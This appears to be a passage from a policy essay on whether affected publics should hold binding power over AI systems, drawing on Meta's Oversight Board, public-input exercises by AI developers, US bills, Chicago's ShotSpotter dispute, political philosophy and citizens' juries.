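Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later gave binding power to a small group of experts. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, includes lawyers, journalists and former politicians. The board hears appeals about posts that Meta's software or staff have removed or left up. Meta has promised to carry out every ruling on a post within seven days, unless that would break the law. It pays for the board through an irrevocable trust. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies and software. Meta must reply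 within 60 days, but it can turn them down.

In June 2023, the board made both kinds of decision in a case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. It also advised Meta to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which Meta refused to do.

Advice has sometimes achieved more than a binding ruling. In one of its first cases, the board considered an Instagram post from Brazil about the symptoms of breast cancer, which Meta's software had removed as nudity. Meta had already restored the post by the time the board ruled, so the ruling changed very little. But the board also recommended that Meta improve how its software recognised text in images, to help it distinguish health campaigns from pornography. Meta did so, and its systems began sending human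 reviewers posts that the software would previously have deleted.

Meta was free to ignore the board on larger questions, and did so in January 2025. It announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and permit some statements about immigrants and gay and transgender people that it had previously treated as hateful. It would also stop using automated systems to look for less serious violations, and would instead wait for users to report them. This last change alone affected far more posts than the board could ever review. Meta did not request a formal opinion from the board before making any of these changes.

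In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and recommended that it assess their effect on human rights. On the same day the board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up three posts from the anti-immigrant riots in Britain the previous summer. Meta had to obey the rulings on the three posts, but it kept its new policies.

### Public input into AI models

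Developers of general-purpose AI models have instead asked a limited number of invited people how a model should behave. This avoids Facebook's turnout problem, but the company is free to reject the answers.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project consulted about 1,000 Americans. Participants proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the most popular principles into a "constitution", a list that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training. They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public's model showed less bias than Anthropic's on nine social dimensions and performed about as well on other tasks.

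*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats this result as a step towards more democratic AI. The result does weaken the objection that taking principles from the public would produce a worse model. But the model built on the public's principles was a research experiment, not a product. The exercise had a smaller effect on Claude 3, which Anthropic released in 2024. For that model, the company added a principle from the public's list about the rights of disabled people.

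OpenAI's main exercise of this kind, in 2025, involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. Staff compared these rankings with those of an AI model they had told to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

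The 80% figure has limitations. OpenAI chose the prompts, and all participants had to be able to read English. The AI model had also learned from data about people's preferences, which could have pushed its rankings closer to the participants'.

LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidance on political content intended for a broad audience. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says the company rejected proposals to let its models produce erotica and political content tailored to particular people, because it considered them too risky. Its concern was reasonable, since participants had judged single answers without considering, for example, how someone might use tailored messages to manipulate millions of voters. But OpenAI could have explained those risks to the participants and asked them again, rather than deciding in an internal review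 and not checking the final changes with them.

OpenAI still makes the final decision on its Model Spec itself. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of staff approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

Participants' views can still be useful to outsiders. In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released a dataset of what participants had wanted from an answer to each of 986 prompts. For a question about universal basic income, they wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) tested these criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, an individual agreed a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The criteria matched the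 group's average ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. They do not oblige OpenAI to change a model, but anyone can now use them to estimate how far it departs from what these participants wanted.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on generative AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and completed the same survey before and after. Most were willing to let chatbots behave like humans or draw on past conversations as long as users knew. Their opinions were better informed than most poll answers, but Meta had not agreed to follow them, and it is hard to trace any particular change in its models to the forum.

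Researchers continue to propose more ambitious versions. *Living constitutions* (November 2026) sets out a process for the public to keep revising a model's constitution instead of contributing once. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the major developers have explored democratic input but do not seem to have adopted it meaningfully.

None of these exercises could have stopped a model's release. The developers had already decided to build a model when they asked how it should behave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) distinguishes this kind of consultation from collective control, which also depends on who takes part at which stage and which design decisions they can influence. OpenAI did not ask whether it should delay its next model, though participants could have called for a delay in a comment. Even if all 1,000 had done so,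 the company would have had no legal duty to wait.

### Demands for public consent to superintelligence

Some campaigners want the public to decide whether companies may build the most capable models. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump.

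The buy-in condition would amount to a public veto. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would stay until the public accepted it. But the single-sentence statement leaves open who counts as the public and how to measure their support. A majority of American voters could not speak for people in India or Nigeria, whom superintelligence would affect just as much. A very demanding standard could also make the ban permanent in practice, much as Facebook's 30% threshold made its users' votes advisory.

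Polls show that many Americans want more control over AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a survey in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place. Austin concludes that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions most people would reject. The polls are evidence that people want regulation, but they are weaker evidence of what people would decide if they had the power. Someone can tell a pollster they want a pause without considering its possible downsides, such as a delay to new medicines. The second poll also asked about AI development together with data centre construction, which many people oppose because of noise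 or electricity prices.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Its members could hear evidence and consider the costs of a pause, which poll respondents rarely do. Because it would be outside every government, the assembly would have no courts or inspectors of its own, so its decisions would be binding only if governments or companies agreed to enforce them.

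### US bills to let the government block a model

Governments have courts and inspectors, and by early December 2026 members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals for using them: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to "The strongest AI bills yet", an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

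None of these proposals is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the proposals' chances, but any bill would normally still need President Trump's signature.

A company could not withdraw a power like this the way Facebook withdrew its votes. But officials would hold the power, and they could decide differently from the public. Suppose a developer applies to release a model that passes every safety test, but 70% of people oppose it because they expect it to eliminate their jobs. If the law lets the regulator block only dangerous models and does not count unemployment as a danger, the regulator has to approve it. The regulator might also have to block a model that most people want if tests show it could help someone make a biological weapon.

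For that second decision, a regulator has clear advantages over a public vote. It can hire specialists and examine test results that would be unsafe to publish. It can also act within days if a model proves dangerous after release, whereas organising a referendum or a citizens' assembly takes months. The company can also ask a court to overturn the regulator's decision if it is unlawful.

The first decision is harder to leave to specialists, because whether people should accept large job losses in exchange for cheaper goods is not a technical question. Voters could influence it only indirectly, by electing the Congress that writes the regulator's legal test and the president who appoints its leaders. Those leaders might be close to the industry, or the president might want models released quickly to compete with China. If the regulator then approved a model that most people opposed, they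 could protest, lobby and vote at the next election, but the model would already be in use.

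## Whether being affected gives people a claim to control

German works councils got their powers over AI from a law, and Facebook's users got theirs from a company's promise. Many campaigners think the affected public should have binding powers even where no law or company has granted them, because of what operators can do to people. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator uses an AI system to exercise power over people.
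2. Those people cannot reasonably leave.
3. Anyone who exercises power over people who cannot leave must answer to them.
4. Taking their advice is not enough to make the operator answer to them.
5. So they should hold some binding power over the system.

The premises hold for only some AI systems. Even where all four hold, the conclusion does not settle how strong the power should be or who exactly should have it.

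### Whether operators exercise power through AI

Much of this software only supplies information, but a city can still use it to decide where to exercise power over people. Until 2024, for example, Chicago used a system called ShotSpotter to detect gunfire. Microphones picked up loud bangs, software identified those that sounded like gunshots and estimated where they came from, and the vendor's staff checked the recordings before alerting the police. The software could not stop or arrest anyone, but each alert sent armed officers to a particular spot expecting to find a shooter, and they might question or search anyone nearby.

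Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, draws on the philosopher of technology Langdon Winner to argue that AI is political in two ways. First, officials can use a design to settle a political question without a vote. If a benefits system makes wrong refusals hard to appeal, for instance, the agency spends less although no legislature has approved a cut. Second, some technologies suit particular social arrangements. Training large language models, for example, takes so much computing power that it favours a market with a few big companies.

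The benefits example supports the first premise better, because it shows who gained power and over whom. A concentrated market may be bad for society without giving any one company power over a particular person. Bogiatzis-Gibbons also accepts that the term "AI system" covers thousands of algorithms that hardly matter. When a library changes how its catalogue sorts results, it influences what people read, but few readers would say the library had power over them.

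### Whether people can leave

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can switch to another one. When switching is easy, the company has a reason to please its users, and they have little need for a vote. For this reason, Ovadya and colleagues would ideally leave most choices about AI to individual users. They add that switching is often harder than it looks, because companies build AI into devices and services that people already depend on.

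In other cases people are free to leave but would lose a lot by doing so. A warehouse worker can resign, and a Chicagoan can move to a suburb. In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, David Hume ridiculed the idea that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages consents to a government by staying in the country. One might as well say, Hume wrote, that a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea. Someone who needs housing benefit to pay the rent is in much the same position as the peasant. The warehouse worker's position depends on what other jobs are available and whether those employers use the same tracking software.

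Many people affected by an AI system don't use it, so they can't choose to leave it. A passer-by whose face is scanned by police has no account to close, and neither does a translator who loses work because clients have bought a general-purpose model. A company can therefore seriously harm other people even if all its users are free to leave.

### What answering to people requires

The third premise, that anyone with power over people who cannot leave must answer to them, needs the most defence, because a well-meaning operator might treat people well without answering to anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that good treatment is not enough. On his account, one person dominates another if they can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without being forced to take the other's interests into account. A slave with a kind master may go for years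 without interference but is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time.

The same reasoning applies to the invented city that gives housing benefit claimants a fraud score. Even if the score is accurate and the benefits office is lenient, claimants are still at the office's mercy if it can lower the cut-off from 80 to 60 tomorrow for any reason it likes.

A sceptic might reply that claimants care whether the rent gets paid, not who could have stopped the payment. Many would probably give up control of a poor system to get an accurate one. This is a good reason to treat freedom from domination as one value among several, and it would weigh heavily if people used their control badly. But claimants are rarely offered that trade, because nobody can promise them that the office will stay lenient. Arkansas's care recipients had relied on the nurses' judgement for years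 when the state replaced it with an algorithm.

Pettit thinks a government avoids dominating its citizens if they can play two roles. As authors, they choose through elections who will make policy. As editors, they can challenge particular decisions before a court, tribunal or ombudsman. He does not give each editor a veto, because a state in which anyone could block any tax would collect no taxes. Instead, he thinks people need the power to trigger a review by an impartial body and to have the government respect the result. His account therefore supports letting affected people start a binding review in which someone else makes the final decision.

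By this standard, the care recipients in Arkansas had only part of an editor's role, because they could challenge in court how the state adopted its rule but not what the rule did to them.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, extend the idea to AI companies. They argue that people can challenge a company effectively only if they can organise, they have information from independent sources, and power is divided so that the company does not judge every complaint against itself. A consultation run by the company usually lacks all three, and it may overlook some of the people the product affects. This is very likely with general-purpose models, because new uses keep appearing after the consultation has ended. A right to challenge the company later lets those people object.

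### How many people count as affected

A claim to control based on being affected depends on who counts as affected. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin found that the principle includes far more people than its supporters usually intend.

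Goodin argued that who a decision affects depends on the decision, which in turn depends on who takes part. Pensioners would be affected if the invented city decided to score everyone, but not if it decided to score only people with irregular wages. The city has to settle who votes before it knows the result, so it would have to include everyone whom any option might affect. Because the options are also chosen, it would have to include everyone who might be affected by other options it could have considered. Goodin concluded that the principle would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. Since that is impractical, he also considered alternatives, such as limiting what a group may decide and making it compensate outsiders it harms.

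Taken literally, the principle undermines the claim campaigners want it to support. The fraud score affects the city's 20,000 claimant households, but also landlords, every local taxpayer, and people in other cities that might copy it. If they all had equal votes, the claimants would again be a small minority, as Arkansas's care recipients would have been in a statewide vote.

One remedy is to give people more say the more they have at stake. Another is to include only those who are subject to the decision's rules. That would include claimants and leave out most taxpayers, but it would also leave out the translator, who has lost work without being subject to anyone's rules. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests separate bodies for important fields. One for the care of older people might include older people themselves, care home staff and managers, and those who look after relatives at home. Groups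 that the organisers left out could object. People could still dispute the boundaries, which Bogiatzis-Gibbons regards as a tension to manage rather than a problem anyone can solve.

Ovadya and colleagues instead narrow the range of decisions. They think the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision has harms or benefits that fall on third parties rather than the operator, when those people cannot easily or reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify a democratic process. They offer these conditions as a rough guide, and some cases meet them much more clearly than others.

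| Decision | Do outsiders bear costs the operator does not? | Can they reasonably avoid it? | Is enough at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraud-score cut-off in the invented city | Yes, claimants may miss their rent | No | Yes |
| Where to put gunshot sensors | Yes, nearby residents get more police visits | Only by moving | Yes |
| How chatty a little-used chatbot is | Hardly any | Yes, users can switch | No |
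| Releasing a model that could replace many workers | Yes, the workers lose income | No | Yes, in many countries at once |

The conditions help identify decisions an operator should share, but they do not determine which affected people should have the most say. The dispute over ShotSpotter was mainly about that question.

### Chicago's gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter's vendor, SoundThinking, had more than 2,000 sensors on Chicago's South and West Sides, where many of the city's Black and Latino residents live, and none downtown or on the North Side. While running for mayor, Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract, and WBEZ's *Mayor Johnson to end ShotSpotter deal after summer* (2024) reported in February that he was about to do so.

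Johnson argued that the system was unreliable and led to overpolicing. He blamed it for the death of 13-year-old Adam Toledo, whom an officer shot in 2021 while responding to an alert. The city's inspector general had found that fewer than one in ten alerts led to evidence of a gun crime. Supporters replied that the alerts brought police to shooting victims when nobody had called 911.

Many of ShotSpotter's strongest supporters represented the neighbourhoods with the sensors. Axios' *Chicago alders vote for greater voice on safety tech* (2024) reported their complaint that the calls to end the contract came largely from progressive activists in areas with less gun violence. In May 2024 the council voted 34–14 that no ward should lose the system without a council vote, but Mayor Johnson ignored the vote. In September the council voted 33–14 to let the police superintendent sign a new contract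 directly. Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter* reported that 14 of the 18 Black members voted in favour. Johnson called the measure illegal and said he would veto it, according to WTTW News' *City Council Votes 33-14 to Again Rebuke Mayor Brandon Johnson’s Decision*. The city stopped using the system that month.

The people most affected disagreed about the system, so the mayor, whom the whole city elected, did not simply overrule them. Jason Ervin, a West Side council member, said the system did not work and was driving residents away from the police. The 12th Police District Council (2024), one of the elected local bodies that advise on policing, thanked the mayor for cancelling the contract. On a single street, the sensors might save a shooting victim and also bring officers to search a teenager who had done nothing. A council member has to represent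 both, and if most residents worry more about shootings, the teenager's interests lose out even in his own ward. The vendor also had an interest in the outcome and helped draft the May order, according to WBEZ's *New police stats give Chicago City Council ammo to support keeping ShotSpotter* (2024).

The case also shows a gap in the argument. The premises concern people under an operator's power, and they most naturally support a power to stop the operator. These council members wanted the city to keep using ShotSpotter, so a right to halt it would not have helped them. A right to demand it would have been a claim on other people's money, since the city had paid more than $53 million for the system since 2018.

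Withdrawing protection from someone who relies on it can fairly be called an exercise of power. The same applies to the new enrollees in Arkansas who waited for care while a judge had blocked the algorithm. Anyone who proposes a power to halt an AI system therefore has to count the people a halt would harm among those affected.

In 2025, the first full year without the system, homicides fell by about 29% across the city and 32% in the neighbourhoods that used to have sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). This counts against predictions that killings would rise, but it does not settle who was right. Homicides have many causes, and the figures cannot show whether faster alerts would have saved some of those who died.

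On 3 November 2026 Chicagoans voted overwhelmingly for the city to restart gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The vote was non-binding. The question, as given in Hecke (2026), *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*, described a technology that informs first responders of gunfire but didn't mention its cost or false alarms. Voters also approved every other question on the city's list by wide margins, according to Myers (2026), *Here’s How Chicago Voted On Millionaires Tax, Public Fairgrounds And Other Referendums*. They might have been more selective if their answers had committed the city to spending money.

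Johnson had already announced a test of a new system in six South and West Side police districts, and the city has since been changing that plan, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. On 18 November, the council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

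### Whether elections and courts are enough

One could argue that Chicago's government is already accountable to its residents. Mayor Johnson did what he had promised voters before they elected him. He is running for re-election, so residents who disagree can vote him out, and anyone he treats unlawfully can sue. New bodies for affected people might only take authority away from institutions that everyone elects.

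But an election is a poor way to decide one question about one system. A Chicagoan who agreed with Johnson about schools and disagreed about ShotSpotter had a single vote to express both views. Elections also help small groups least. Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a country with two parties that both support unlawful surveillance of the same minority. Even free elections there would offer that minority no real choice. Courts can protect small groups, as the Dutch court did when it ruled against the SyRI fraud-detection system, but only if an operator has broken a law.

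Bogiatzis-Gibbons sets out two standards for improving on this. The weaker one covers only AI that governments use. Citizens must be able to find out that a system exists and what it is for. Elected representatives must pass a law specifically authorising its use, so that an agency cannot buy predictive software the way it buys ordinary office software. An authority independent of the executive must also supervise the system. San Diego's police could not have met this standard when they began using cameras that the city had bought for a traffic project.

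Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes the idea of the independent authority from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a separate branch of government to audit and discipline officials. Taiwan has a version of it, called the Control Yuan. A similar body for AI could restrict a system, change it or end its use. Creating one would require too much constitutional reform in most countries, so a more realistic option is an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause. The agency would have binding power over operators, but the affected public would not hold that power.

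The stronger standard also covers companies, and gives control to the people who use a system or feel its effects. A national citizens' assembly would decide which purposes AI may serve, and bodies for particular fields, such as older people's care, would make more detailed rules. Bogiatzis-Gibbons insists that their decisions be binding, because participation could otherwise become a cynical way to dispose of people's concerns. Members would mostly decide what AI may be used for, and sometimes how a workplace may use it, but would not have to choose software settings. In an Amazon warehouse, for example, workers' representatives could oversee a rule requiring the company to track parcels rather than people.

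In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich questions whether more participation is a good way to improve AI governance, given the resources it takes and the institutions that already exist. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that a legislature can give new bodies a clear mandate for a limited time or purpose, and that those bodies can question experts who disagree with one another. This is a fairly good answer to the worry that the bodies would rival the legislature, because the legislature would create them and could abolish them.

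The proposal does less to show how affected people would control anything in practice, since it leaves open how to choose members and count their votes. If care companies and their staff held most of the seats on the body for older people's care, older people could lose every vote. The weaker standard is easier to defend, and a country that met it would close much of the gap that elections and courts leave.

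### Whether being heard is enough

The fourth premise is that advice alone does not make an operator accountable to people. Some psychological research seems to count against this premise, because people often accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair.

In a well-known experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work on a task for which an experimenter set a target. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some could comment only afterwards, and some could not comment at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest. But those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did, even though their comments could not change the target.

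Later studies suggest that this effect has limits. Stacy Ulbig's *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008) used survey data to separate whether people felt they had a voice in government from whether they felt that voice had any influence. People who felt they had a voice but no influence could be at least as dissatisfied as those who felt they had no voice. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) studied "pseudo voice", in which managers ask for opinions they do not intend to consider. Employees who suspected this spoke up less and had more conflict with one another.

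Both findings come from surveys, so unhappy people may have been quicker to assume that nobody was listening. But the findings fit with the experiment if the pleasant effect of speaking wears off. The students commented once, on a minor matter, to someone they would probably never deal with again, whereas residents and employees have years to notice what happens to their suggestions.

Giving people control over a result makes it seem fairer more reliably than explaining it does, at least in small groups. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues had an algorithm divide goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not make the division seem fairer, and explaining how it had reached the result had mixed effects. Letting the members adjust the division together consistently made it seem fairer. Discussing changes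 helped them see that no division could please everyone, and they could allow for things the algorithm had not taken into account. However, everyone with a stake in the goods took part, whereas claimants adjusting a benefits algorithm would also be spending the money of people who were absent.

These studies measure whether people feel a procedure is fair, so they can't show whether it is. The students who commented too late to have any influence still felt better about the process. If that feeling were enough, a city could sign a contract for a fraud-scoring system, open a comment form the next day, and claim to have treated claimants fairly. Similarly, Pettit's slave would still be a slave even if he were content with his kind master. People can also feel cheated by a fair procedure, as when they lose a properly run court case.

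How people feel still matters, because they are unlikely to use a complaints process they consider a sham, and a respectful hearing is worth something even to those who lose. An operator who listens may also make better decisions. But an operator who can ignore all feedback does not have to answer to the people who give it, just as Johnson did not have to answer to the council in May 2024. A duty to reply with reasons would make the operator more answerable only if a court could enforce it. The fourth premise therefore holds, but affected people could make an operator answer to them by going to court, without having the final say.

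### Treating affected people as rights-holders

The argument so far is moral, and an operator can agree with it and do nothing. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) argue on legal grounds that affected groups should participate. They surveyed laws and official guidance in the United States and the EU and found that lawmakers increasingly mention these groups but seldom require anyone to obey them.

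The GDPR, for example, tells organisations to seek people's views when they assess risky uses of personal data, but official guidelines suggest a simple survey could be enough. The introductory notes to the EU's AI Act say that public bodies may choose to involve affected groups when they assess a high-risk system. Seattle reserved at least five of the seven seats on its surveillance technology working group for organisations that serve or protect heavily surveilled communities, but the group only advises.

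Kaminski and Malgieri trace this pattern to an odd alliance between community activists, who wanted communities to have control, and regulators and companies, who wanted flexible ways to manage risk. Both sides could support "stakeholder participation", and the result was usually a weaker form of it.

Kaminski and Malgieri propose treating affected people as rights-holders rather than just as stakeholders, a group that also includes the vendor and the taxpayer. Someone whom an algorithm discriminates against has a right that the other parties must respect. Individuals already have rights to privacy, to equal treatment and, in many places, to contest an automated decision. Since much of the harm from AI falls on whole groups, Kaminski and Malgieri argue that people should be able to exercise these rights as a group.

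This approach avoids much of Goodin's problem, because only people whose rights are at stake have a claim, not everyone with an interest. It also leaves some people out, however badly they are affected. The translator who loses work to a model, for example, has no right to keep those clients. Rights also differ between countries. The US Constitution, for instance, gives people no right to privacy against companies.

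The powers Kaminski and Malgieri suggest include a veto that companies would have to obey and a group right to contest a system, so that one representative challenge could make an operator redo its decisions about everyone in the group. They also suggest that regulators could set a threshold of objections that would trigger a new risk assessment, or a recall if the number was very high. They warn that strict rules could burden small companies, exhaust community groups and let well-funded organisations take over, so they recommend public money to help affected groups take part.

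They also warn that a lack of objections does not show that a system is harmless. Robodebt shows how easily a threshold for objections could fail for this reason. If a review had required objections from even 1% of the people who later got refunds, the tribunal's 431 decisions questioning income averaging would have fallen far short. A threshold based on the number of rulings finding the same fault would have worked much better, because a few dozen could have been enough.

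Kaminski and Malgieri draw on the legal scholar Ngozi Okidegbe, who argues that oppressed groups need the power to stop governments from using harmful algorithms on them. A majority will rarely ban technology aimed mainly at a minority, though it may ban technology that threatens its own rights. This is the best reason to give people more than Pettit's right to a review. In Chicago, though, a veto for the South and West Sides would probably have gone unused, because most of their representatives wanted the sensors. The veto would have protected the people police stopped after false alerts only if they could have used it without their neighbours' agreement.

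## Whether people with a power to halt would use it well

People can have a good claim to control an AI system and still control it badly. Critics of giving the public binding power warn that people may misunderstand the system, that the most motivated may drown out everyone else, and that a majority may sacrifice a minority. They also argue that stopping a system can do more harm than leaving it on, and that a country or company that lets the public halt AI will fall behind its rivals.

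### Whether lay people know enough

People who cannot tell a bad system from a good one that sometimes fails may halt the good one. Suppose the invented city's fraud score wrongly stops payments to 3% of the households it checks, while investigators working without it would wrongly stop 5%. A panel of residents who hear from a mother who missed her rent because of the score may vote to switch it off, and more families will then miss their rent. *Algorithm Aversion* (Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, 2015) gives some reason to expect this. In its experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make mistakes, even when the algorithm had done better.

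The main evidence on the other side comes from citizens' juries. These are small groups, usually chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and agree on recommendations. The recent juries on AI had no power to halt a system, but their conclusions show what lay people want after several days of discussion.

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and drafted 20 proposals, which appear in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They wanted a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a tax on providers whose products cause lasting job losses, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They opposed letting AI make decisions in their place, but none of their proposals would halt AI in general, and one would provide long-term funding for AI research.

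Young people in Ireland came closer to endorsing a halt. In the National Youth Council of Ireland's *NYCI AI Youth Juries Report* (2026), six juries with 48 members in all supported keeping Ireland's moratorium on new data centres until there were safeguards such as renewable energy and sustainable water cooling. An earlier Irish jury of 24 people, which discussed AI in healthcare in late 2024, called the technology "a defining opportunity for Ireland" and made 25 recommendations, including strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

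These juries asked for conditions and limits, which is evidence against the fear that lay people would reject whatever they do not understand. But a general recommendation is easier to make than a decision about one system's error rates. Some panels have considered more specific questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with control groups for comparison.

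How much jurors knew is less clear. The organisers of the Swiss assembly drew its members from 734 people who had answered a survey, 53% of whom said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. Members then spent most of one day on introductions to the subject and questioned more experts the next morning. The final report includes their ratings of the process but no test of what they had learned.

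In early 2024, a Belgian panel of 60 people met over three weekends and saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications. The organisers left out how the technology works because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological". Missions Publiques, which specialises in citizen participation, reported that members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. A few admitted that they knew too little about AI's effects on the economy to say much about them.

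Swiss members also became more favourable to AI, but that does not show that they learned anything. They may have picked up the outlook of the experts they met. An AI research centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly. One of the centre's professors gave the main introduction, and when the members requested research funding, they named EPFL as an example. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and their request may be sensible, but it still illustrates Bogiatzis-Gibbons's warning that experts can capture a deliberative body if it does not hear from competing experts.

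Research on how people change their minds is more encouraging. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that groups' opinions tended to move towards positions that members had supported in discussion, especially when those positions were well justified. An argument's novelty had no such effect. This suggests that people respond to reasons, although a well-argued claim can still be false.

The best reply to the objection is that many decisions about AI are not mainly technical. People can decide whether wrongly stopping 3% of payments is acceptable when the alternative is 5% without understanding the software. Officials do not always understand it either, as those in Arkansas admitted about their care algorithm. But a panel can compare error rates only if someone has measured them and the operator discloses them. For some questions, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, panel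 members would need more than a few weekends of preparation.

### Whether those who turn up speak for those affected

Public meetings and petitions favour people with spare time and a strong motive. If these people could halt a system, they might stop one that most of those affected want. The best evidence that this happens comes from housing.

Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston between 2015 and 2017. They recorded comments from 3,123 people on plans to build more than one home, and found 2,580 of those people in the state's voter file. These speakers were 59 years old on average and 43% were women, while other voters were 51 on average and 51% were women. The speakers had voted in about half of elections, almost twice the rate of other voters. In Arlington,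 where the researchers also checked property records, renters made up 39% of residents but only 22% of speakers.

Sixty-three per cent of comments opposed the proposed housing, and 14.6% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these places chose to keep a state law that promotes affordable housing. Even in Cambridge, where 80% had backed the law, only 40% of comments favoured new homes.

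The comparison is imperfect, because someone can sincerely support affordable housing and object to a badly planned building next door. But Einstein and colleagues have a good explanation for the large gap. Neighbours bear the traffic and noise of a new building, while slightly lower rents benefit the whole region. Many future tenants live in another town and may never hear about the meeting. A better mix of speakers would probably not have solved this. Older speakers were no more likely than younger ones to oppose a project, and women were slightly less likely than men to support one. When the same towns moved their meetings online, participants were still older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than local voters.

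The same imbalance could arise with an AI system that slightly helps many people and seriously annoys a few. But the people with the strongest motive to turn up may also be the ones the system has harmed, like the disabled people in Arkansas who testified about their care. Though unlike most voters, they were typical of those who had lost hours of care. Capture by well-funded groups is more worrying, as when the bail industry spent money on the Proposition 25 campaign in California.

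Selection by lot is the usual remedy, because it reaches people who would never attend a meeting, and lobbyists cannot know in advance whom it will pick. Some self-selection remains, because people who are picked can decline. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered the survey and 177, about one in 40 of those invited, were willing and able to attend. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers. The organisers corrected for this by weighting the final draw, and graduates got 37.5% of the 40 places.

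The Belgian organisers sent half of their 16,200 letters to less well-off people, paid each panel member €320 and arranged childcare. They had aimed for 7% of the panel to have no more than a primary education, but only two of the 60 members (3%) did. A lottery with this much support is far more representative than an open meeting, but it may still miss some of the people who depend most on public benefits.

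A draw from the whole population also rarely picks anyone from a small affected group. A 40-person panel drawn from all of Arkansas would have had about a 90% chance of including none of the state's care recipients. Organisers could have drawn members from the list of recipients instead, but no such list exists for people whose faces police cameras have scanned.

### Whether a majority would protect a minority

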